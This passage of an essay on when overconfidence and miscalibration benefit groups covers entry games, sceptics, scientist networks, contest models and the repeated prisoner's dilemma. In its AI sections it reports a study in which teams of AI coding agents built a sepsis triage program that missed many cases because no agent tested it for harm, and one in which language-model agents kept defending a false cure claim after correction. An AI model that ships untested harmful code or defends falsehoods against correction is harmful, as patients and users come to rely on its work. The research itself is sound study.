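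This evidence fits the model only loosely. People who say they could start a business may be right, and more people may have learned how in a country with many entrepreneurs. The model is about how long a fixed number of entrepreneurs persist, whereas the data measure how many entrepreneurs there are. In the example without rank rewards, optimism raises every find by the same 39%, which would leave the Gini coefficient unchanged because it compares incomes in proportion to one another. Howes and colleagues describe their evidence as only correlational.

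### Entry into a crowded market

Persistence can help others because they share in what the searcher finds, but entering a market can hurt existing firms because the newcomer takes some of her profit from them. If an activity's effect on others is negative, even a calibrated person does more of it than is best for the group, and overconfidence makes matters worse.

Camerer and Lovallo tested this in the laboratory in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Participants decided whether to enter a market in which their profits depended on their rank. In some rounds ranks were random, and in others they depended on skill. According to Innovation Growth Lab's database of such experiments, more people entered when skill counted. With random ranks, the entrants together made an average profit of $16.87 and lost money in 6% of rounds. With ranks based on skill, they lost an average of $1.56 and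 lost money in 42% of rounds.

A loss to entrants isn't always a loss to society. The experiment had no customers, who in a real market might gain from lower prices or more choice. But anyone who defends overconfident entry has to show that such gains exceed the entrants' losses, not just that some entrants succeed.

It is also uncertain whether a false belief caused the extra entry. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people like to bet on uncertain outcomes in areas where they feel competent, and that overconfidence plays no part, and they report an experiment that supports this. Other experiments found too many entrants in markets with easy tasks and fewer in markets with hard ones. This fits overplacement, which is also more common on easy tasks. If the same holds outside the laboratory, overconfidence may draw people into opening cafés more than into the difficult research where persistence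 would have the largest spillovers.

### Learning the wrong lesson from failure

Henry never revises his belief about the drift, however badly his search goes. Real people do learn from failure, but an overconfident person may blame the wrong thing. In *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence*, Ba and Gindin (2021) consider two engineers on a joint project who overrate their own ability and don't know how good the project is. Leaving effort aside, suppose an engineer's result equals his ability plus the project's quality, and both are really 10. An engineer who is certain his ability is 12 sees a result of 20 and concludes that the project's quality is only 8.

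An overconfident person who has become too pessimistic about a project may work less or more, depending on the kind of work. If effort achieves more on a good project, he works less, so his overconfidence makes him give up sooner. If extra effort can make up for a poor idea, he works harder. In that case, his partner's response can deepen his pessimism, because when both work harder and the results still fall short of their expectations, each becomes even more pessimistic and works harder still.

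Ba and Gindin proved that a lone worker can only lose from this mistake, but two partners can both gain if each benefits from the other's effort and the error makes both work slightly harder. As in the first section, the gain arises because the error offsets an externality that each ignores. But an overconfident person may persist or quit after bad news depending on what he blames for it, so an observer can't predict his response from his overconfidence alone.

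### One sceptic among a hundred

Too much doubt may also be useful in research, which needs people who look for mistakes. In *Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Wei Dai (2010) argues that a group can benefit when some members are too confident in a new idea and others are too doubtful, because the confident ones work out its applications and the doubtful ones look for its flaws. Self-interested researchers would otherwise do too little of both, because everyone can use the resulting knowledge.

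Dai gives an example with 100 agents who all think, correctly, that an idea has a 99% chance of being true. Checking for a flaw would cost one agent $1. If there is a flaw, knowing about it would be worth $10 to each agent. The agent who checks can expect a benefit of 1% of $10, or 10 cents, so no calibrated self-interested agent does it. Yet if one did, the group would gain $10 on average for a cost of $1.

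Now suppose one agent thinks the idea has only an 80% chance of being true. It expects to gain $2 from checking, so it pays the $1 to check. The benefit to that agent is really worth only 10 cents, but the other 99 agents gain $9.90 between them. Any agent less than 90% confident would also check.

The group needs only one sceptic, though. If all 100 agents put the chance at 80%, each would be willing to check but would rather someone else did it. Suppose they decide at the same moment, without communicating, and each checks with the same probability. In equilibrium, each thinks there is an even chance that somebody else will check, because only then is the expected gain from checking $1. The idea then goes unchecked about half the time. Dai is therefore arguing for a spread of opinions, though he adds that the spread among people today may well be too wide.

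### Rotas, dice and payments

Readers of the post proposed several ways to get the idea checked without anyone misjudging it, such as having the agents take turns. Over 100 such ideas, each agent would pay $1 once and gain 10 cents per idea, or $10 in all. If the others can see who skips a turn and exclude that agent from later benefits, even a selfish agent has a reason to do its share.

Each agent could also decide at random whether to check. If each checks with a probability of 1 in 100, there is a 37% chance that nobody does. A probability of about 1 in 43 maximises the group's expected net gain, at about $6.70. Two or three agents then check on average, and nobody checks about 10% of the time. A rota or a single sceptic would bring $9, but with random checking nobody has to keep track of whose turn it is.

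Payment also works. If the other 99 agents each paid one cent, the checker would receive 99 cents in addition to its own 10-cent benefit and come out 9 cents ahead. Agents that cared about the group's total gain would need no payment, but they would still have to decide which of them should check.

Dai's example assumes that the agents cannot set up a government that collects taxes or enforces contracts cheaply, and that coordination costs are too high for them to solve the problem another way. Payment then fails, and an agent whose turn comes up still loses 90 cents by checking. Another reader pointed out that dice also need coordination, because an agent accepts the risk of having to do the work only if the others accept it too.

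This answer is sound within its limits, but it leaves only a narrow case for the false belief. The group must be unable to coordinate, and it must happen to contain someone who is wrong about the right idea by the right amount. An agent who is 91% sure doesn't help. One reader doubted that human errors tend to serve group goals and thought that most individual errors are also errors for the group. Dai's conditions don't hold in a company that runs 100 AI agents, because it can assign one of them to check. They are more likely to hold among agents that belong to different companies.

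Dai's second argument applies even to people who share a goal. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Someone who is 99.9% sure of an idea may therefore miss a flaw that a doubter would spot, even if both try equally hard. Paying that person to look for flaws can increase their effort but may not make them doubt the idea. Readers suggested using devil's advocates, and compared them with prosecutors and defence lawyers, who must argue one side whatever they believe. Another proposal was that each member keep a different unlikely theory under consideration and bring it to the group if its probability rose far enough. Members would then attend to different theories without anyone having to misjudge how likely those theories are.

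### Two methods, one slightly better

Groups of researchers can also stop testing an idea because they have all seen the same misleading results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with simulated scientists who choose between two methods, which succeed in 50% and 49.9% of trials. In each round, every scientist runs 1,000 trials of whichever method currently looks better and shares the results with their contacts. The methods are so close that the worse one has a nearly even chance of doing better in any round. The whole group can therefore abandon the better method permanently, like the agents in Banihashem and colleagues' model.

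In Zollman's simulations, groups of scientists settled on the better method more often when each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours than when everyone saw all the results. With less communication, one scientist's run of unlucky results didn't lead the whole group to abandon the better method.

Stubbornness can have the same effect. Suppose a scientist's opinion of a method rests on eight earlier trials, half of them successes. If she then sees eight successes in 12 new trials, her estimate of the success rate rises from 50% to 60%. With 100 earlier trials, half of them successes, it would rise only to 52%. Zollman made some of his scientists overprecise by giving them opinions as firm as if they rested on thousands of earlier trials, when there had been none. With opinions this firm, the groups in which everyone saw everything did best.

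The two remedies did harm when both were taken too far. When scientists were very stubborn and also saw few results, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that groups need "transient diversity", which lasts long enough for them to test both methods properly and then disappears.

Zollman's main historical example is the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, partly because it used a stain that doesn't show them clearly. Most researchers then worked on stomach acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Zollman suggests that researchers might have found the cause sooner if fewer people had read the 1954 study or if more had refused to believe it. Researchers who later analysed the medical literature of the period dispute this and argue that similar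 cases may be hard to find in the history of science.

### Scientists who reject surprising results

In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) add confirmation bias, the tendency to trust evidence that fits what one already believes. Their scientists choose between the same two methods and always accept their own results, but may reject other people's. If a scientist thinks a result had probability λ, she accepts it with probability λ^t, where t is the strength of her bias. At t = 0 she accepts everything. If λ is 10%, she accepts the result 56% of the time at t = 0.25, 32% at t = 0.5 and 18% at t = 0.75.

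Groups settled on the better method more often as t rose from 0 to 0.75. A scientist who preferred that method needed more bad news before she gave it up, so somebody was usually still testing it when the evidence improved. But the groups also took longer to agree, and at t = 0.75 a few still hadn't agreed after 30,000 rounds, whereas all the unbiased groups had agreed within 10,000. Gabriel and O'Connor note that a group that must act soon may prefer a quick decision to a better one.

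Part of this effect comes from ignoring evidence in general. A scientist who knows nothing about a method considers all 1,001 possible results of 1,000 trials equally likely. At t = 0.5 she rejects about 97% of them, even though none conflicts with her beliefs. The bias therefore works partly like Zollman's sparse networks, in which scientists see less of one another's data. This can't be the whole explanation, because bias also helped when Gabriel and O'Connor tried a version in which scientists consider only which method a result supports.

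Bias begins to do serious harm when scientists reject some results every time. In their original study, Gabriel and O'Connor had scientists ignore any result whose probability fell below a fixed threshold. A low threshold sometimes helped slightly. With higher thresholds, groups split into camps that ignored each other's results, and fewer scientists ended up with the right belief. A scientist who accepts a surprising result one time in 20 will eventually change her mind, but she may never do so if she rejects it every time.

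In a talk at LSE, Zollman described a related model in which biased scientists do better than unbiased ones. He warned that small changes in who talks to whom can turn such a community's results from excellent to abysmal. Bias also adds little when the problem is easy, since unbiased groups usually find the better method anyway. A designer would have to know how hard the problem is and how the group communicates before choosing a level of bias.

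Funding can substitute for miscalibration here too. A funding body could pay some scientists to keep testing the less promising method while everyone updates correctly on all the results. It could also end the funding once the answer was clear, whereas a bias is harder to remove. Some cooperative learning algorithms make agents discount bad results so that they don't give up on a good option too early.

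### Diversity among AI researchers

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply this work to AI in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, arguing that deep discoveries are more likely to come from diverse teams of AI agents than from a single very capable one. Diverse teams consider more hypotheses and are slower to settle on a misleading answer. Some members can also follow the evidence cautiously while others pursue speculative ideas. The argument is based on history and on simulations like Zollman's. It doesn't require any agent to hold a false belief, since agents can differ in training, data or assigned method and still be calibrated.

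Overconfidence may even reduce diversity if it makes the wrong theories attractive to others. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who collect data, build small neural networks to explain it and copy parts of one another's theories. The scientists judged theories by their fit to the data collected so far, and consistently overestimated how well their own theories described the simulated world. When they preferred to copy the theories that seemed most successful, they weeded out poor explanations but explored fewer alternatives and missed better ones. Their theories became worse when their copying was adjusted to make those theories look as good as possible.

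Henry's optimism keeps him working on a project that others would drop. In Louis and Dubova's simulations, everyone overrates theories that already look good, and copying each other concentrates their effort on those theories. An exaggerated belief helps a group explore only if it makes some members do something different from the rest.

Another problem with groups of language models is that agents can voice disagreement without any of them revising its beliefs. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) had groups of five agents discuss a false claim, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer. After four turns, the agents received a correction from an authoritative source. In some groups, agents whose answers became too similar were told to find a flaw or blind spot in the consensus. In others, the agents kept different personas throughout.

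With GPT-4o mini, temporary dissent raised the share of groups that abandoned the false claim by 17.7 percentage points, while permanent personas lowered it by 8.1 points. This is roughly what Zollman's idea of transient diversity would predict. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instruction to dissent made the answers more varied, but about a quarter of the groups abandoned the false claim whether or not they received the instruction. In a sample of answers given after the instruction, 94% of Gemini's still defended the false claim, often by inventing a new explanation for it, compared with 24% of GPT-4o mini's.

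Gemini's answers give some support to Dai's worry that an assigned critic may not really doubt the claim. But they don't show that a sincere sceptic would have done better, since Arman didn't vary how strongly the agents believed it. Both models are also small and well behind current ones.

### A safety lead for a team of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a case close to Dai's, in which every member of a team would benefit from a check that nobody makes. They compared single agents with teams that built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model.

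The agents had two conflicting goals. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. To reach 95%, the program had to treat at least 27 of them, which would cost $1,445 per patient on average even if it treated nobody else. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice between these goals as the standard for the team.

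With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 points for two other models. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. On a second task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

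Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Each coder tended to stay within its own part of the work. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people who would act if they were alone fail to act in a group. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Another language model judged these behaviours from the transcripts and had to quote evidence, but it knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgements.

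Dai's agents fail to check because checking isn't worthwhile for them. These agents were cooperative and shared a goal but still didn't check, so a shared goal can't always replace a sceptic. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems.

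Naming one coder as safety lead helped much more. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any coder's files. Teams with a lead scored 26 points higher than ordinary teams on the sepsis task, mostly because they tested the program and fixed the problems they found. Much like an agent whose turn has come on Dai's readers' rota, the lead had a reason to look for problems and the authority to act on them, so it didn't have to overestimate the program's danger.

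The lead alone was less reliable with some models. The most dependable remedy combined the lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The document alone raised the sepsis score by 15 points without making the agents test more, apparently because they wrote more cautious code. The lead and the document together raised it by 32 points. On the news recommender, the combination brought teams to within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which still had an 8-point gap. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on that task, and all the models came from one company, so other teams may need a different remedy.

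## Overconfident rivals for a contested resource

An overconfident entrepreneur may leave other people a discovery they can use, but when two rivals want the same thing, most of what one gains by being bold comes from the other. Overconfidence can still spread in such contests, and some biologists think this is why people rate themselves so highly. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011) mention in *Evolution* that 94% of college professors consider their teaching above average. They were commenting on a model that Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published the same year in *The evolution of overconfidence*.

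### Johnson and Fowler's model

Suppose Ivy and Jack both want a prize worth r. If only one of them claims it, that person gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither claims it, it goes to waste. Each misjudges the other's strength, and each claims the prize if they think they are stronger.

Johnson and Fowler gave each rival a bias, k, which it adds to its own strength before comparing itself with its opponent. Rivals with a positive k are overconfident, and those with a negative k are underconfident. Overconfident rivals overestimate their own ability, which leads to overplacement because they don't add the bias to their opponent's strength.

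In the simplest version, each rival's estimate of the other's strength is wrong by a fixed amount ε, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. If Ivy and Jack are unbiased and their strengths differ by more than ε, only the stronger one claims the prize. If the gap is smaller than ε, each claims it half the time.

Now suppose Ivy becomes overconfident by exactly ε while Jack stays unbiased. Her behaviour changes in two situations:

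- When she is stronger by less than ε, she used to claim half the time and now always does. Jack claims half the time, but she wins any fight, so each extra claim is worth r − c/2 to her on average.
- When she is weaker by between ε and 2ε, she used to stay out and now claims half the time. Jack always claims, so each extra claim costs her c.

If errors are small compared with the usual differences in strength, both situations are equally common. Ivy then gains from her bias if r − c/2 is greater than c, so the prize must be worth more than 3/2 times the cost of fighting. The same calculation applies if Jack is also overconfident by ε, so neither would gain by becoming unbiased. A larger bias would only draw them into more fights they lose. Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence is the only equilibrium when r/c exceeds 3/2.

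When the prize is worth less, so that r/c falls between 1/3 and 3/2, unbiased rivals do best. Below 1/3, underconfidence spreads. In a version of the model where errors can take any value, some bias in one direction or the other beats none at almost every ratio. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, put the threshold for overconfidence in that version at an r/c of 0.7. Van Veelen and Nowak note that the model can also produce a stable mixture of overconfident and underconfident people.

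Ivy benefits from her bias even if Jack knows nothing about it, whereas the overconfident fund managers described earlier profited only if their rivals knew about the bias and traded less.

### What the rivals earn together

Johnson and Fowler's assumptions are enough to work out when the bias also benefits the population. Together, the two rivals earn r if exactly one claims the prize, nothing if neither does, and r − 2c if they fight.

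Let P be the share of meetings in which the gap in strength is smaller than ε. In those meetings, unbiased rivals leave the prize unclaimed a quarter of the time and fight a quarter of the time, so they lose r/4 + c/2 on average. Their expected total is

r − P(r/4 + c/2).

If both are overconfident by ε, the stronger one always claims, so the prize never goes to waste. But the weaker one now claims half the time whenever the gap is smaller than 2ε. Let Q be the share of meetings in which it is. A fight costs the pair 2c and happens in half of those meetings, so their expected total is

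r − Qc.

Overconfidence raises the population's total if P(r/4 + c/2) > Qc. When errors are small, Q is twice P, and the condition becomes r/4 + c/2 > 2c, or r/c > 6. When r/c is between 3/2 and 6, selection therefore favours a bias that lowers the total.

Larger errors lower the upper threshold slightly. If the difference in strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and ε is 0.5, P is 38.3% and Q is 68.3%, so overconfidence raises the total if r/c exceeds about 5.1. The table shows the totals when a fight costs each rival 10.

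| Prize | What selection favours | Total if both are unbiased | Total if both are overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No bias | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 | Overconfidence | 16.2 | 13.2 |
| 40 | Overconfidence | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| 60 | Overconfidence | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| 80 | Overconfidence | 70.4 | 73.2 |

With a prize of 20, Ivy and Jack each earn 8.1 on average if both are unbiased. If only Ivy becomes overconfident, she earns 8.8 and Jack earns 5.9. Jack then does better if he becomes overconfident too, but both then earn 6.6, less than when both were unbiased. The two investment funds that hired overconfident managers were in the same position.

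The thresholds for the individual and the group differ so much because Ivy's extra claims always hurt Jack. When she is slightly stronger, half of her extra claims take a prize he would have had to himself, and force him to fight as well. When she is weaker, he keeps the prize but has to fight for it. As with entry into a crowded market, her overconfidence adds to a harm she already ignores.

Overconfidence can still raise the rivals' combined payoff, because the rule makes unbiased rivals too cautious. An unbiased rival who thinks she is slightly weaker stays out, even though the other may stay out too and leave the resource unclaimed. Overconfidence makes that less likely, and if the resource is valuable enough, the benefit outweighs the harm from the extra fighting.

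The thresholds still differ if errors are small and normally distributed instead of taking only two values. Overconfidence then spreads when r/c exceeds 0.8, but the population gains from the bias that selection produces only when r/c exceeds about 6.6. When r/c is 2, selection leads rivals to overestimate their strength by about half a standard deviation of the error, although the population's total payoff would be highest with no bias.

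### Bold decisions without a false belief

Ivy could do just as well by knowing her true strength and claiming the prize unless Jack seems stronger by more than ε. Van Veelen and Nowak point this out and suggest that further research could show whether people overrate themselves or know the odds and fight anyway. Johnson and colleagues also accept that the model's behaviour matches that of a fully informed, rational actor who adds a particular risk premium to every decision.

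They nevertheless see a reason for the bias to evolve. They draw on error management theory, which holds that when one kind of mistake does more harm than another, it can be best to err toward the less harmful one. A smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast is annoying, but one that misses a fire can be deadly. An animal could in principle weigh the odds and consequences each time, but a fixed bias needs less information and may be quicker. Natural selection can also only improve what already exists, so it may produce a bias even if a better solution was possible.

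In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (2013), Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues argue that such explanations are incomplete. They distinguish cognitive biases, which distort what an animal believes, from outcome biases, which distort what it does. An outcome bias is always suboptimal, but a cognitive bias can be optimal if it leads to the right behaviour. A theory of why a belief is false must therefore also explain what limits the mechanism that turns beliefs into actions. In Johnson and Fowler's model, the limit is the rule that a rival claims the resource only if it thinks it is stronger. Without this assumption, selection would still favour bold claims, but overconfidence would not be needed to produce them.

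Whether Ivy is overconfident or just bold makes no difference to the group. If she and Jack are perfectly calibrated but each claims the prize unless the other seems stronger by more than ε, they get into exactly the same fights. Correcting their beliefs would therefore not recover the lost payoff, but a rule that settles who gets the prize would. If they tossed a coin for it, their total payoff would always be r, which is more than in either column of the table. But the stronger rival would have to accept the result, and the prize might go to the one who would make worse use of it.

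### Bluffing and punishment

Ivy can also bluff by trying to convince Jack that she is stronger than she is, which requires no false belief on her part. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) simulates thousands of players who compete with their neighbours in a network, and lets both overconfidence and bluffing evolve. Each player has a fixed true strength. Adding its overconfidence to this gives the strength it believes it has, and adding its bluff gives the strength it displays. A player claims the prize if its believed strength exceeds the strength its neighbour displays. An adjustment to this comparison makes the whole population more or less willing to fight. As before, true strength decides a fight.

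Players tend to copy the traits of neighbours who earn more. Without punishment, players who bluff only a little disappear first. Among the bluffers who remain, the more overconfident do better because others' displays don't scare them off as easily. Eventually both bluffing and overconfidence settle at a high level.

Li and colleagues report which traits spread, but their rules also show how such an arms race can affect the group. Suppose there is no adjustment, and every player overrates itself by 0.8 and bluffs by 0.8. The two exaggerations cancel out, so the stronger player claims the prize and the weaker one backs down, just as they would if everyone were accurate and honest. If players bluff by more than they overrate themselves, two players of similar strength scare each other off and neither claims the prize. Overconfidence then helps the group, but only by offsetting the bluffing.

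Players who lose a fight in this model are punished with some probability, which lowers their overconfidence and bluffing to the lowest levels in the population. Punishment reduces both traits, but making it more likely has only a slight effect. Players' willingness to fight matters much more, because a fight reveals how strong they are. When everyone was very willing to fight and punishment was certain, overconfidence almost disappeared. Bluffing was harder to remove, especially when players had eight or sixteen neighbours instead of four. Punishment also fell mainly on weak players, while strong ones became more overconfident and bluffed more, since they could usually win if challenged.

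Overconfidence may make a bluff more convincing. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, because someone who believes their own exaggeration shows no nerves. *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser* suggests that some overconfidence helps people argue more persuasively for themselves. But if everyone exaggerates, listeners should stop believing confident claims.

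Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that listeners still have reason to believe overconfident people, because overconfidence leads to harmful mistakes that able people can more easily withstand. The University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* compares this to a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can carry. On this theory, listeners discount what people say about themselves, so they underestimate anyone who isn't overconfident. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one values equal gains, limits the damage from overconfidence, and because others usually can't see it, overconfidence still signals ability.

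If this is right, overconfidence benefits the group by helping people find out who is capable. But it also leads to bad decisions, and a test of ability might provide the same information with less harm.

### How well the model fits people

Johnson and Fowler suggested that prizes were usually worth the risk of a fight during human evolution, which would explain why people are overconfident today. *Overconfidence is universal?* questions whether people are generally overconfident. It notes that the model also predicts underconfidence, depending on the ratio of benefits to costs, and reports that overconfidence in the four populations it studied varied with the task, people's knowledge of it and the incentives. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that some evidence contradicts the error-management explanation of optimism. Since nobody knows the typical ratio of benefits to costs in the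 human past, the theory can accommodate either bias after the fact.

A simulation of war gives results similar to those of Johnson and Fowler's model. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) had overconfident, unbiased and underconfident states compete, and the overconfident ones came to predominate at the others' expense. Overconfident states can win such a competition, but the additional wars may still leave the world as a whole worse off.

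### When AI agents compete

Overconfidence could spread among AI agents in the same way if developers let different versions compete and kept the winners. Suppose two agents can each start work on a job that only one of them can be paid for. If both start, both use computing time, but only the better one gets the fee. Selecting agents by net earnings would reproduce the model. If developers instead counted only the jobs won and ignored computing time, losing a contest would not hurt an agent's record. Starting more jobs could then only improve that record, so nothing would limit overconfidence.

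Keeping only the very best performers can also favor overconfident agents that were merely lucky. Van Veelen and Nowak give the example of roulette, where people who think they have a talent for the game lose money on average but also win the largest amounts. Suppose 500 agents each make 100 even-money bets on a European wheel, while 500 calibrated agents don't play. The gamblers lose 2.7 bets on average, but about 36% of them finish ahead. If a developer keeps the 100 richest agents, all of them will be gamblers. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) finds the same danger in biology, where success depends mostly on chance instead of heritable qualities when selection is too strong.

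Developers can avoid this by selecting agents for something other than winning. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (Innocenti and Rozzi, 2026) simulates agents whose survival depends on how close their beliefs are to the true probability of an event. Some agents know how reliable their evidence is, while others choose between overrating and underrating it. The most successful are conformists, who choose whichever interpretation brings their belief closer to the population's average. Overconfident agents, who choose the interpretation that best fits what they already believe, do relatively well only when the event is easy to predict. Overconfidence that helps agents win fights may therefore hurt them when they compete on accuracy.

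A developer can also train an agent to state accurate probabilities and separately decide how readily it should claim a job. The biological reasons for combining the two in one bias, such as evolution's need to build on what already exists, apply much less to a designed agent. Keeping the two separate protects people who rely on the agent's stated confidence, but it doesn't stop wasteful contests. To stop those, the developer has to reward the agents for their combined earnings or give them a rule for dividing the work.

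Copies of the same model would have nearly equal abilities, which makes overconfidence look better than it does in the table. All their contests are close, so P and Q are both 1, and overconfidence raises the total whenever r/c exceeds 2. If a job pays 40 and a contest costs each agent 10, two unbiased copies earn 25 together on average, and two overconfident copies earn 30. A scheduler that assigned the job to one of them at random would earn the full 40.

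Agents from different companies may have no scheduler they all accept. Each company then has the same incentive as Ivy and Jack to make its agent bolder. A marketplace offering the jobs could remove much of that incentive by assigning each job before work starts, or by charging agents for the losses their failed claims cause others.

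## Limited reasoning and cooperation in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each of two people gains by not cooperating, but both would be better off if both cooperated. If both look after themselves, they both lose, even if neither makes a mistake. People who reason poorly can therefore do better together than people who reason well, because their mistakes can lead them to cooperate.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect.

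| | Liam cooperates | Liam defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kate cooperates | 3 each | Kate 0, Liam 5 |
| Kate defects | Kate 5, Liam 0 | 1 each |

If Liam cooperates, Kate gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So she defects whatever she expects him to do. Liam is in the same position, so each ends up with 1 when they could both have had 3 by cooperating.

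### Ten rounds with a known end

Playing many rounds can give Kate and Liam a reason to cooperate, because each can punish the other later. But suppose both know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In round 10 there is no later round in which to punish anyone, so both defect. In round 9 both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so neither has a reason to cooperate and both defect again. The same argument applies to round 8 and every round before it. Game theorists call this backward induction. Kate and Liam end up with 10 points each, when cooperating in every round would have given them 30 each.

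Suppose instead that they cooperate by default and each carries the argument back only one step. Each then defects in round 10, expecting the other to cooperate, and earns 28. If both carry it back two steps, they defect in rounds 9 and 10 and each earns 26. Each further step they both take lowers both scores by another 2 points. But if only Kate takes the second step, her better reasoning raises her score from 28 to 30 and lowers Liam's from 28 to 25.

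The bet between Erin and Frank unravelled in the same way, but that saved them from a pointless bet, whereas the unravelling here destroys something valuable. In both cases, the false belief is about the other player's next move.

### Too little memory to count

Abraham Neyman showed that players can also avoid the backward-induction outcome without any false belief. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), he assumed that both players know the game perfectly and want only to maximise their own payoff, but can use only strategies of limited complexity.

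The limit applies to finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. A machine needs only two states to play tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It needs ten states to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, because if its partner always cooperates, it can keep track of the round only through its own state.

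Suppose Kate's and Liam's machines can have at most four states and both play tit-for-tat. Each player earns 30 points. Kate could gain 2 points by defecting in the last round, when Liam can no longer respond. But a four-state machine can't count to the last round without defecting at least twice on the way. Each early defection gains 2 points at once but loses 3 when Liam retaliates, so Kate can at best break even.

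A five-state machine could cooperate four times, defect in round 5 and then repeat the cycle, defecting again in round 10. It would earn 31, so mutual tit-for-tat would no longer be an equilibrium.

Neyman's theorem also covers machines that can easily count the rounds. As Neyman restates it in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the theorem applies to any whole number k, provided the number of rounds T is large enough for that k. If both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the players' average payoffs are within 1/k of full cooperation. This works by making cooperation itself use up memory. For example, the players can begin with a random series of moves that each must remember and reproduce later. A machine that used some of its states to count the rounds would be unable to reproduce the series, and its partner would stop cooperating.

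The same chapter shows that limiting only one player's memory can be enough for cooperation. But if both players' machines can grow exponentially with the length of the game, the limit no longer matters and both players always defect.

These results show that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen, since two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium. Cooperation is even harder to sustain if players prefer simpler machines when the payoffs are equal. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that cooperation then can't be the solution even if the game goes on forever. For example, if Kate plays tit-for-tat and Liam never defects, she never needs the state in which she punishes him, so she drops it, and he can then exploit her.

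Evolution may not preserve cooperation either. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) simulated populations playing a game of fixed length. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually exploited and eliminated it.

### A partner who might reciprocate

Players with unlimited memory can cooperate too, if one of them isn't sure how the other will play. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) tries to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for at least part of a game with a known end. Suppose Liam thinks there is a 10% chance that Kate simply plays tit-for-tat and a 90% chance that she is as calculating as he is.

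Liam could cooperate until Kate first defects and then defect for the rest of the game. If she plays tit-for-tat, he gets 3 points in every round, 2 more than if both always defected. If she is calculating, he loses at most 1 point, in the round when she first defects. Over ten rounds he can expect to gain at least 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 points compared with constant defection.

Kate then has a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player even if she is calculating. If she defects while Liam is still cooperating, she gains 2 points immediately but reveals that she is calculating. Both players then defect by backward induction and get 1 point in each remaining round. She does better to wait until the game is nearly over before defecting.

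Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With the payoffs above and a probability δ that Kate plays tit-for-tat, the players can reach equilibria in which nobody defects while more than 3 + 6/δ rounds remain. If δ is 10%, this is 63 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds they cooperate for at least the first 937. If δ is 1%, it is 603 rounds. Kreps and colleagues note that these limits are loose, so the players may cooperate for much longer.

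None of this requires miscalibration. If one in ten of Liam's possible partners plays tit-for-tat, his 10% estimate is right. He can even know that Kate is calculating, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She then keeps cooperating in the hope of fooling him, and he pretends to be fooled because he benefits from cooperation too. Cooperation collapses only when it is common knowledge that she is calculating. Common knowledge is also the condition that rules out speculative trade in Milgrom and Stokey's theorem.

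A false belief could still help. If only 1% of partners play tit-for-tat but Liam thinks 10% do, and Kate knows he thinks so, the guaranteed period of cooperation grows by 540 rounds in a long game. But Liam's mistake is misplaced trust in other people, not overconfidence. A designer of AI agents could get the same benefit without a false belief by making one agent in ten a real tit-for-tat player and telling the others.

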